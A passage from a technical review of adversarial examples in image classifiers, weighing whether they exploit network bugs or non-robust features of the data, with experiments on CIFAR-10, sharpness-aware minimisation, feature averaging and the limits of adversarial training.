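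A standard targeted attack follows the gradient towards the target class, and that gradient probably points partly along real patterns in the data. Nakkiran's example is an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the attack tends to make the picture slightly bluer. A network trained on many such pictures can then learn to associate blue with planes.

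To keep such patterns out, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and had the attack minimise the sum of two losses:

L(f, x + δ, t) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y).

Here f is the attacked network, t the target class, fᵢ one of the ten other networks and y the true label. The first term pushes f towards predicting t. The second keeps the other networks predicting y, so the attacker gains little from a change that would fool all of them.

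Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained network that had not been used in the attack. The last column of the table shows how accurately a network trained on the perturbed images with their target labels classifies unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

| Budget | Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
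| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The network's 2.5% accuracy was worse than guessing because it had learned the rule linking visible objects to labels. In the ℓ∞ experiment, 75.9% of its answers matched the shifted label. Crawford and colleagues also ran a version with random targets, where the visible object did not predict the label. Their new network reached 11.3% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing, compared with 62.0% for standard perturbations. This result is easier to interpret, because even a faint pattern of the target class should have raised the accuracy well above chance.

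In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They accept that overfitting and high-dimensional geometry can also produce adversarial examples. Their thesis requires only that some adversarial examples reverse useful patterns, because repairing a network's faults would then not be enough to make it robust. This claim is weaker than their original paper's title suggests, and it leaves open what proportion of adversarial examples do this.

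### A dataset with no brittle patterns

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which every picture is either all white or all black. White pixels have the value +1 and black pixels −1, each shifted by random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. A classifier that adds up the pixel values and takes the sign can withstand a change of up to 0.9 in every pixel.

A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels was far more fragile. A change of 0.01 per value reversed its prediction on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, and became fragile later, when it fitted the wrong labels. A network can only fit a mislabelled white picture by using its particular pixel noise, so its output has to change steeply over tiny distances. Engstrom and colleagues point out that ordinary networks trained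 on these squares do not become vulnerable without label noise or overfitting.

Overfitting is one possible source of bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another, which is that features overlap in layers with too few dimensions to keep them apart.

The squares also show a problem with the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Nakkiran argues that every dataset has such features under that definition, because for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. For the squares, one such feature is a function that gives a picture's colour if every pixel is within the normal noise range, and the opposite colour otherwise. It predicts the label exactly as well as the colour does, but an attacker can reverse it by changing one pixel by little more than 0.1. It meets the definition, although nothing in the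 data is brittle. Researchers therefore need an experimental test to tell bugs from features.

### Comparing an attack's effect on independent copies

Crawford and colleagues based their test on Nakkiran's idea of using other networks. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies in the same way from different random starting weights, and averaged the copies' class probabilities. They then gave each successful adversarial example the score

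JS(p(x), p(x + δ)) / (the average JS between unaltered pictures of the two classes).

Here p is the copies' averaged output, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The two classes are the original one and the one the attacked network now predicts. A score of 1 means the copies respond to the perturbation as strongly as to a change from a typical picture of one class to a typical picture of the other. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, so the example is probably a bug of the attacked network.

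Suppose there are two classes, and the copies normally assign a probability of 95% to the correct one. If the perturbation lowers this to 90%, the score is just under 0.10. If it lowers the probability to 50%, the score is about 0.54. An example that scores above 0.10 may therefore leave the copies' answer unchanged, so a cut-off at 0.10 counts only the clearest bugs.

The score relies on the assumption that independently trained copies use the same predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues cite evidence that convolutional networks reach similar decision boundaries from different starting weights. They expect the assumption to fail where results vary a lot between training runs. They also think bugs and feature-based examples lie on a continuum.

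A second experiment supports the distinction without using the copies to judge the outcome. Crawford and colleagues made standard and Nakkiran-type examples with a budget of 16/255, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. The attacked network still gave the target class for 95.1% of the standard examples but only 3.9% of the Nakkiran-type ones. It went back to the original label for 85.7% of the Nakkiran-type examples. Training with these changes encourages a network to rely on patterns that survive them, so a perturbation that stops working after a slight crop is unlikely to contain such a pattern.

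### How often standard attacks find bugs

The table shows results for two ResNet50s trained on CIFAR-10, one normally and one adversarially. "Low scores" is the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary: correct under attack | Ordinary: low scores | Adversarial: correct under attack | Adversarial: low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
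| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Most attacks that succeeded against the ordinary network at the smallest budget hardly affected the copies, but almost all of those at a budget of 8/255 did affect them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that exploiting a bug often requires a smaller perturbation than exploiting a non-robust feature. They also conclude that gradient-based attacks tend to exploit features once the budget is large enough, because predictive patterns affect the loss most.

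The fall to 0.2% is poor evidence that the ordinary network has few bugs within a budget of 8/255. Any perturbation allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and at 3/255 low-scoring attacks already fooled the network on more than a third of the test pictures. Nakkiran's attack also used a budget of 8/255, and it nearly always succeeded with almost no effect on other networks. The 0.2% instead reflects how a standard attack uses the budget. An attack that runs for a fixed 100 steps can keep changing the picture after the network's answer has changed, and the extra changes may alter patterns that the copies share.

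The same caution applies to comparing the two networks. At 8/255, low scores are far more common for the adversarially trained network, but it also makes far fewer errors. Both kinds of attack need a larger budget against it, and at larger budgets the share of low scores declines much as it did for the ordinary network. Crawford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against bugs as well as making features more robust. Their results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, show this more clearly. At a budget of 5/255, adversarial training reduced the error rate under attack from 82.5% to 17.9%, and the share of low scores among successful attacks from 21.5% to 14.2%.

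### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If bugs and non-robust features are separate weaknesses, some training methods might reduce one and leave the other alone. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, seems to do this. It trains a network to have a low loss even after the worst small change to its weights:

min over w of E[ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v, x, y) ].

The method favours weights in a flat part of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. It was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, and its training uses no perturbed images.

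Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that SAM also improves robustness to small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 51.8% and left accuracy on unaltered images at about 94.5%. Adversarial training reached 84.8% under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 89.2%.

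They propose that SAM makes networks rely more on robust features. A layer that computes Wx gives a slightly different result if either the weights W or the input x changes, so training against one kind of change may help against the other. They also prove that SAM gives more relative weight to the robust first input value in a version of the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. By their approximation, however, a weight perturbation of 0.1 increases that relative weight by only about 0.7%. Adversarial training with ε = 0.02 triples it if the weak values have η = 0.03.

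Crawford and colleagues disagree with this explanation. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, their SAM-trained network classified 79.1% of pictures correctly and the ordinary network 66.5%, while the share of attacks with low scores fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. If every error counts as a successful attack, low-scoring attacks fooled the ordinary network on about 22% of all pictures and the SAM network on about 6%. Higher-scoring attacks fooled the ordinary network on about 12% and the SAM network on about 15%, so the whole improvement came from fewer low-scoring attacks, or bugs. On SVHN, at 3/255, the share of low-scoring attacks fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

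They also measured how large a perturbation must be to change a network's answer when the attacker uses only the copies' gradients and so has to rely on shared patterns. The table gives the average sizes for CIFAR-10.

| Training | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38 | 3.3 |
| SAM | 0.38 | 3.3 |
| Adversarial | 1.61 | 13 |

SAM did not make the shared patterns any harder to reverse, which also explains why it does not lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Non-robust features help to classify those pictures, so removing them would probably lower accuracy, whereas removing bugs does not.

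One weakness of the comparison is that the copies used to score the SAM network were also trained with SAM. If SAM makes independently trained networks more alike, the scores could rise because the networks share more faults. But that alone would not explain why the SAM network resisted more attacks.

### Is a sharp loss surface the mark of a bug?

Crawford and colleagues turned to SAM after plotting the loss around individual adversarial examples. Around a bug, the loss for the target class had a sharp minimum, so a small random change to the picture raised the loss steeply. Around examples that used shared patterns, the loss was about as curved as around unaltered pictures. Crawford and colleagues suggest that sharpness plays a fundamental role in bugs.

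However, sharpness also depends on how far an attack has gone. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for a measure called relative sharpness in a network's final layer. For a single input it is

‖w‖² · Σ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · ‖φ‖²,

where w is the layer's weights, φ the activations that enter it and ŷⱼ the probability given to class j. With two classes, the middle factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided and only about 0.02 when it is 99% sure. A confident network is therefore on a flat part of the surface, whether or not its answer is right. In an earlier paper, *The Uncanny Valley* (2024), the same team found that the surface becomes sharper as an attack approaches the point where the label changes, then flatter if the attack continues.

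An example that has only just crossed the decision boundary could therefore look sharp whatever weakness it exploits. Crawford and colleagues changed the picture, while Walter and colleagues studied changes to the final layer's weights, so their measures differ, but a fair comparison would still have to match examples by confidence.

Measures of final-layer flatness can also change when a model's predictions don't. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same weights to every class leaves each prediction unchanged. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this can make a common measure of relative flatness arbitrarily large. The SAM experiments are better evidence than the plots for a link between sharpness and bugs, because they show how changing the training method affected attacks.

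### Patterns that only some networks share

Li and colleagues doubt that even perturbations that transfer between networks reflect real features of a class, because non-robust features from supervised networks are much less useful to networks that learn without labels. They compare such features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training pictures of one class. A network learns to rely on the mark because it predicts the label, even though it isn't a real feature of the class.

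The comparison with backdoors is only partly convincing, because an attacker creates the correlation between a backdoor mark and the class, whereas networks trained on perturbations can classify unaltered pictures, in which nobody has planted anything. Crawford and colleagues count a pattern as a feature of the data if independently trained supervised networks share it. Li and colleagues also require it to help networks trained in other ways. They disagree largely about what to call these patterns, and both sides can accept the same measurements.

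Li and colleagues' second argument concerns the training sets rebuilt from a robust network's features. If these sets contained only robust features, and the vulnerability came from the data, any network trained on them should be robust. They trained networks on such a set with four learning methods and attacked them with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 3.5% with supervised training and 0.2% with the worst of the four methods. Rebuilding the images from a robust contrastive network instead raised the worst result only to 1.2%. They conclude that some of the vulnerability comes from the models.

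At an attack budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network of Crawford and colleagues was right 61.6% of the time, while the one trained on their rebuilt set was right only 2.0% of the time. Their scores suggest that this vulnerability comes mostly from features rather than from bugs on the model side, since only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the second network had low scores. The results at 5/255 are a fairer test, because standard attacks tend to score higher as the budget grows.

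| At 5/255, share of all pictures | Trained on rebuilt set | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under attack | 9.3% | 78.8% |
| Fooled, low score | 28% | 9% |
| Fooled, higher score | 63% | 12% |

The last two rows again treat every error as a successful attack. The networks' accuracies differ by 69.5 percentage points, and higher-scoring attacks account for nearly three quarters of that difference. Most of the gap comes from non-robust features that re-emerged when the network trained on supposedly robust pictures, though bugs also contribute.

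### Entangled features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are small parts of robust patterns, which could explain how they survive in pictures rebuilt to exclude them. For example, a robust feature might respond to the whole shape of a dog, and a non-robust one to the texture of its nose. Rebuilding a picture so that it contains the dog may then also reproduce the texture of the nose.

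To test this, they trained a network on pictures that an attack had perturbed towards fixed wrong targets, so that only non-robust features pointed to the correct class. They then tested it on pictures rebuilt from the features of adversarially trained networks. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the network should have done worse than guessing, because it had learned to associate the robust ones with the wrong classes.

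The classifier scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing gives 10%, and between 21.8% and 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11%. The margin over guessing is small on CIFAR-10 but substantial on ImageNet, where the scores are about double the guessing rate.

These results do not show exactly how the features are related. The rebuilt pictures could contain non-robust detail because that detail is part of a larger robust pattern, or because the adversarially trained networks still use some non-robust features. Either would help explain the robustness gap.

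### Is transfer a fair test?

Most of this evidence uses transfer between networks to decide whether an attack exploits a pattern in the data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay on adversarial examples, gives the intuition. If several people each write a program in a hurry, the programs are unlikely to have the same bug. Similarly, a perturbation that fools many networks probably exploits something they all learned from the data.

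The transfer test can fail in both directions. In the artificial task, one network could average the first 5,000 weak values and another the remaining 5,000. Each would be right about 98% of the time. An attacker who shifts only the first 5,000 values by 0.06 would reverse the first network's answers without affecting the second's. The perturbation does not transfer, even though it reverses a pattern that predicts the label very well.

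*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses a similar thought experiment, in which two models are trained on separate parts of the input. It also describes a dataset on which two models with access to the same inputs were still vulnerable to small perturbations, but to different ones, so an attacker had to combine two perturbations to fool both models.

Real networks seem to share only some of their non-robust features. One network may rely on a dog's nose and another on its ears, though both features help in recognising dogs. Springer and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 test pictures from the features of one ordinary network, and another ordinary network with the same architecture classified 58.3% of them correctly. When they rebuilt the pictures from a slightly robust network, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1/16, the figure was 79.9%. Similarly, targeted attacks made on an ordinary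 network rarely worked on other architectures, but those made on a slightly robust network worked much more often.

Transfer also depends on how the attacker searches. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) reports that adversarial examples transfer better if the attack looks for flat regions of the loss, although the theory behind this is undeveloped. Li and colleagues attacked a contrastive network using two different objectives. The standard contrastive objective reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on that network from 78.5% without an attack to 70.3%. A simpler objective, which only moved the network's internal representation away from its original value, reduced it to 33.2%. Some of the poor transfer between learning methods may therefore come from the attack and not from a lack of shared features.

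Conversely, networks can share a fault that reflects no real pattern. Two ResNet18s trained on the same black and white squares must fit the same wrong labels, and may become fragile in similar ways. The programs in the essay's comparison have different authors, but the copies Crawford and colleagues used have the same architecture, training method and training pictures. A high score shows that the attack exploits something such networks share, which could be an accident of the training sample or a tendency of the architecture.

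If the copies really do learn the same patterns, a low score is more informative than a high one. A stricter test is to train a new network on the perturbed inputs with random target labels and see whether it can classify unaltered inputs. In the task with two halves, it could do so by learning the pattern in the first half. Training on Nakkiran-type examples gave no such benefit, so they are unlikely to contain a useful pattern that the other networks had overlooked. For high scores, a better control would be to train the copies on separate samples of the data, so that they shared its real patterns but not the chance patterns of one training set.

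## Why does training produce reliance on non-robust features, and what does adversarial training change?

Networks trained separately on the same images rely on many of the same non-robust features, although nobody trains them to be fragile. The second claim in the chain is that ordinary training leads to this reliance. Explaining this requires showing that the ordinary loss permits a non-robust solution and that gradient descent tends to reach it even when a robust one exists.

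### A loss that ignores perturbations

Cross-entropy depends only on the network's scores for the training inputs. Any pattern that raises the score of the correct class lowers the loss, whether or not an attacker could reverse the pattern.

In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, with its robust first input value x₁ and 10,000 weak values, the lowest possible cross-entropy comes from the score

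2.94·x₁ + 600·(average of the weak values),

which is the logarithm of the odds that the label is +1. For a typical input of class +1, the first term is 2.94 and the second is 600 × 0.03 = 18. The best classifier by this measure gives the non-robust feature about six times as much influence as the robust one. An attacker who shifts every weak value by 0.06 turns the 18 into −18.

A classifier for this task must use the weak values to reach the lowest loss. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study data in which either kind of feature would be enough. They describe one network that uses only robust features and another that uses only non-robust features. The ordinary loss of each approaches zero as its weights grow, but under attack the first is almost always right and the second almost always wrong. Since minimizing the ordinary loss doesn't favor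 either network, which features training selects depends on the path that gradient descent takes.

### Strong but sparse, weak but dense

The artificial images of Li and Li consist of many patches, each of which is a list of d numbers. Every class has a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v, which are vectors of length 1, and the features of all classes are perpendicular to one another. Each patch of an image contains one of its class's two features:

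αu + noise, or βv + noise.

The strength α of u is much larger than the attacker's budget ε, while the strength β of v is at most roughly ε and similar in size to the noise. An attacker can therefore erase v from a patch but can only weaken u. Patches with v far outnumber patches with u. Li and Li compare the robust patches to a cat's ears or an elephant's nose, and the non-robust ones to textures that look like noise to a person.

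The network has several filters for each class. It applies a class's filters to every patch and adds up the responses to get the class score. Each response is a smoothed ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, rises as the cube of the input just above zero, and then becomes linear.

During training, the weights of each filter are approximately Au + Bv, where A and B start out small and random. Because the response starts as a cube, its slope is proportional to the square of the input. Early in training, A and B therefore grow at rates proportional to

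A² × (the sum of α³ over the robust patches) and B² × (the sum of β³ over the non-robust patches).

In the simulation that accompanies the proof, each image has one robust patch with α = 2 and fifteen non-robust patches with β = 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. If A and B both start at 0.01 and follow these rates, A is about 0.02 when B reaches 1. Growth speeds up as the weights increase, so a moderate difference in rates gives B a very large lead. By the time B reaches 1, the network classifies the training images confidently, so the gradient of the loss is close to zero and A hardly grows any further.

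Li and Li prove that ordinary training produces a network that classifies nearly all new images correctly, even after the robust features are deleted. An attacker can fool it almost every time by replacing v in each non-robust patch with the non-robust feature of another class. This perturbation depends on the image but not on the trained network, so it works on any network trained the same way, which fits the finding that adversarial examples transfer.

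The proof requires a great many non-robust patches. If robust features are ten times as strong as non-robust ones, more than 1,000 non-robust patches are needed to outweigh one robust patch, because the strengths are cubed. A small filter has only about 1,024 positions on a CIFAR-10 image. With a plain ReLU, the strengths α and β would not be cubed, so eleven non-robust patches would be enough, but growth would no longer speed up and the non-robust features' lead would be smaller.

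Gradient descent does not always lead to reliance on non-robust features. Li and Li cite earlier work on linear classifiers for data drawn from Gaussian clusters, where ordinary training and adversarial training against ℓ2 perturbations produce the same decision boundary. In their own model, the reliance comes from the combination of dense weak features and a nonlinear network.

Adversarial training changes the growth rates by moving every image one gradient step away from its correct class, within the attack's budget, before each weight update. A and B then grow at their earlier rates multiplied by the cube of the fraction of the feature that remains after the attack.

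At first the weights are small, the attack barely changes the images, and the network learns non-robust features as before. Once B is large enough, the attack erases v and B stops growing. The attack can remove at most ε/α of a robust feature. In the simulation, ε is 1.2, so at least 40% of u remains and A keeps at least 0.4³, or 6.4%, of its original growth rate. A grows slowly but eventually overtakes B. The change came after about 150 of 1,000 passes through the data. Before then, the network classified all unaltered test images correctly but none under attack.

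Li and Li also tracked feature learning on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to rebuild one set of images from the features of an ordinary network and another from those of an adversarially trained network, then measured accuracy on both sets throughout training. Ordinary training mostly raised accuracy on the images rebuilt from the ordinary network. Adversarial training limited that increase and raised accuracy on the images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network.

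This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it. The two sets come from networks trained by the two methods being compared, so each method might do best on its own set for reasons unrelated to how strong or dense the features are. A stronger test would be to measure the strength and density of features in real pictures, and then predict which ones a network learns first. The proof also covers only two-layer networks and one-step attacks.

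### Brittle averages of robust features

The brittle patterns in that model are already in the data. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can also create a brittle feature by combining individually robust features.

The data form k clusters, about half of them labelled +1 and the rest −1. The cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and have length √d, and each data point is a centre plus random noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. A two-layer ReLU network learns to tell the classes apart. Half of its hidden units add to its output and half subtract from it.

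One might expect different units to specialise in different clusters. Instead, the weights of every adding unit approach a multiple of the sum of all the positive centres, S₊, and those of every subtracting unit approach a multiple of the sum of all the negative centres, S₋. The label is the same for every positive cluster, so training pulls each adding unit towards all of them. The score becomes proportional to

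ReLU(S₊·x) − ReLU(S₋·x).

For an input at one of the positive centres, the first term is d and the second is 0, because the other centres are perpendicular to this one. An attacker subtracts 1/k of every positive centre from the input and adds 1/k of every negative centre. If each class has half the clusters, the first term falls to d/2 and the second rises to d/2, so the score is zero and a slight further push in the same direction changes the answer. The perturbation consists of k perpendicular pieces, each of length (√d)/k, so its length is √(d/k).

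With d = 3,072 and k = 10, that is about 17.5. The nearest centre of the other class is 78.4 away, so no classifier could withstand perturbations longer than half that distance, 39.2, at both centres. A network with one hidden unit per cluster gets within a constant factor of this limit. The noise in an ordinary data point does not cause misclassification, although its length is about 55, three times that of the attack.

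Each cluster's feature is hard to reverse, since the attack changes it by only a tenth of its full size. The network is fragile because it adds up these changes, just as a linear unit adds up small changes to many pixels. The sum meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, but it is fragile only because of how the network combines the data's patterns.

The proof assumes very small starting weights and a dimension d that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰. These conditions are probably stricter than necessary, because a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions gave the same averages.

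Li, Pan and colleagues also prove that more detailed labels can prevent the averaging. If every training example is labelled with its cluster, gradient descent produces units that each align with one cluster centre. Subtracting the total probability of the negative clusters from that of the positive ones gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. This method needs no adversarial training, but someone has to know the clusters and label every example by cluster.

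A network can fit even these labels and still be fragile. Each unit could combine its own cluster's centre with the sum of all the centres in its class. Such a network would classify clusters almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) would still change the class predicted by its two-class version. Training with these labels works because gradient descent happens to find a different solution.

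To test the remedy on real images, the team merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet18 on the two group labels and another on the original ten labels, then used both to predict each image's group. The network trained on ten labels was more robust to ℓ2 attacks. The same was true on MNIST, where the two groups were odd and even digits.

However, finer labels have limited benefit, and ordinary ten-class networks remain extremely fragile. Feature averaging could still occur within each class, since "dog" covers many breeds and poses, but this explanation would require clusters that nobody has yet labelled. Finer labels also give the network more information in general, so the experiment does not isolate averaging as the cause.

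### Using too little of the signal

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that a network is vulnerable because it uses only a small part of the information that separates the classes, so an attacker needs to change only that part.

Their simplest example has d random training points in d dimensions, each with its own class, and a linear network that outputs 1 for a point's own class and 0 for all the others. The output for one class then cannot depend on any direction that the other d − 1 points span. This leaves only one direction, and the component along it of that class's own point is typically about 1, although the whole point has length √d. A perturbation of constant length can therefore change the answer, however large d is. A classifier that picks the nearest training point would withstand a perturbation of about √(d/2),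 which is 39 for d = 3,072.

Gao and colleagues use this comparison to argue that the gap between random and chosen perturbations does not explain fragility, because the nearest-point classifier has such a gap too. It withstands random noise of order d but chosen perturbations only of order √d, while the corresponding figures for the network are √d and a constant. Gao and colleagues think an explanation must instead show why the network does so much worse than the best classifier on the same data.

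The analysis of general networks uses the angle θ between the direction in which the score changes fastest and the direction from an input to the nearest example of another class. If the score's slope stays similar along the way, an attack needs only about |cos θ| times the perturbation that would defeat the best classifier.

This measure also applies to feature averaging. With ten clusters, the cosine between the averaged direction and the line joining two opposite centres is √(2/10), or 0.45, which matches the ratio of the two lengths calculated above (17.5/39.2). In both averaging and compression, the network's score changes fastest in a direction that differs from the one separating an input from the nearest inputs of another class, even though averaging combines too many features and compression uses too few.

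Gao and colleagues conclude that the fragility comes from the classifier, not from non-robust features in the data. Like Springer and colleagues, they suggest that a non-robust feature may be a fragment of a robust one. If so, removing it from the data would be a mistake.

The evidence from real images is thin. On four ImageNet pictures of English springers, changing the network's answer to "Afghan hound" took a perturbation of 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound picture. The cosines were close to zero, but this does not prove that the network has discarded useful information. Most of the difference between two photographs is background and pose. A good classifier should ignore these, so its cosine would also be small.

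An MNIST test avoids much of this problem. Gao and colleagues erased part of a handwritten seven until the network classified it as a one, then compared the length of an attack with half the size of that visible change. Across five digits, the attack was 25% to 82% as long as half the visible change, a much smaller shortfall than on ImageNet.

### When attack and defence go in circles

Li and Li's proof that adversarial training works relies on small weight updates between attacks. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) analyse what happens if the defender instead trains a new classifier to completion after every attack. They treat this as a game in which the attacker and defender each respond as well as possible to the other's last move.

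The classifier is linear, and each input value averages μ times the label. A value counts as non-robust if |μ| is no larger than the perturbation budget ε. For example, a value with μ = 0.03 is non-robust when ε = 0.06.

1. The classifier gives the value a positive weight, because it points towards the correct label.
2. The attacker shifts the value by 0.06 towards the wrong label, so its average becomes −0.03 times the label.
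3. The defender trains on the shifted data and gives the value a negative weight.
4. The attacker reverses the shift, and the average becomes 0.09 times the label.
5. The defender gives the value a positive weight again, and the cycle repeats.

In each round of adversarial training, the classifier learns to exploit the previous attack and is open to the next one. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, training never converges and the classifier keeps a substantial part of its weight on those features.

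The game does have a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust value by exactly μ, which makes its average zero. The value then carries no signal, so the classifier gives it zero weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has this same classifier.

The defender can also reach a robust solution by minimising the worst-case loss directly. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst perturbation for any set of weights, so the defender can account for how the attack changes with the weights.

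An experiment compared the two methods on artificial data with about 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time. The alternating method produced a classifier with 100% accuracy without an attack and 0% under attack. Direct minimisation produced one with 70% accuracy in both cases.

Practical adversarial training usually updates the weights only slightly before computing a new attack, which makes endless cycling less likely. In an MNIST experiment with zeros and ones, the two methods were about equally robust when the defender took one gradient step per round. The alternating method's accuracy under attack fell by 10 percentage points with two steps and by almost 20 with three. The proof therefore shows the risk of fitting each attack too closely and does not conflict with the result of Li and Li.

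### How robust have networks become?

Many published defences turned out to be much weaker than their inventors believed. In response, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every network with AutoAttack. It excludes defences that rely on randomness or on gradients that are zero almost everywhere, because these often obstruct the attack without making the network much more robust.

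The table shows the record-setting networks in the benchmark's model collection as of August 2025. The test is CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Year | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the 2024 robustness record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a large residual network on 500 million samples, most of them pictures made by image generators. Adversarial training at this scale takes a lot of compute, because with a ten-step attack each training step needs about nine times as much as an ordinary one.

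To estimate how far more computing power could take this approach, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and E the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E depend on the quality of the pictures. The fit predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic pictures of perfect quality.

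Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading 2024 chips. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates the curve by almost nine orders of magnitude, and a more efficient training method or a better architecture would change that curve. The figure is best read as evidence that scaling up 2024 methods would be a very slow way to make progress.

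Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked pictures that the record network got wrong. Based on their answers, the team judged that the labelled object was no longer recognisable in 727 of the pictures. In 39% of those 727, the network and most of the human reviewers chose the same wrong class.

The true label of such pictures has arguably changed, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Excluding them raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. The human figures are based on the assumption that people would correctly classify every attacked picture that the network got right. The study was small and its participants were not independent, but it shows that a budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what a person sees.

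### What the gains reveal about the cause

Adversarial training does change which features a network uses, as the altered horse suggests. A successful attack on an ordinary network usually leaves the visible object intact, whereas an attack on a very robust network sometimes has to change it. The fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues also supports this conclusion, since a new network learned much about the true classes only from perturbations made with an ordinary network.

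It is harder to tell how much of the gain in robustness comes from that change. Adversarial training also lowers a network's slopes, flattens its decision boundary and enlarges its activation regions, and it may alter how features share units. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it reduced the extra vulnerability caused by enlarging pictures, which adds no new patterns. Adversarial training could therefore improve robustness even if non-robust features were not the main problem.

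Adversarial training also has side effects beyond the loss of brittle features. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures in heavy fog, while three adversarially trained networks managed only 22.0% to 38.8%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, but here it seems to have made the networks depend on something that fog destroys.

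Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, as one would expect if it discards useful features. But on the leaderboard, accuracy with and without an attack rose together as networks and training sets grew, so some of the early loss must have come from too little data, smaller networks or poorer training methods. Adversarially trained networks are still less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary networks, which classify nearly all CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

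Scores from Crawford and colleagues show roughly how much of the gain from adversarial training comes from resisting attacks that transfer between networks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255, attacks that also affected independently trained copies fooled the ordinary network on about 85% of pictures and the adversarially trained one on about 12%. Attacks that hardly affected the copies fooled the ordinary network on about 14% and the adversarially trained one on about 9%. Most of the measured improvement therefore involves patterns that networks share, although standard attacks tend to understate the role of bugs.

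Experiments that change only the data or only the labels are better suited to finding the cause. Ordinary training on the images rebuilt by Ilyas and colleagues produced a somewhat more robust network than ordinary training on the original images, and that gain cannot come from a different loss or from exposure to attacks during training.

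## Does storing many features in few units create non-robust directions?

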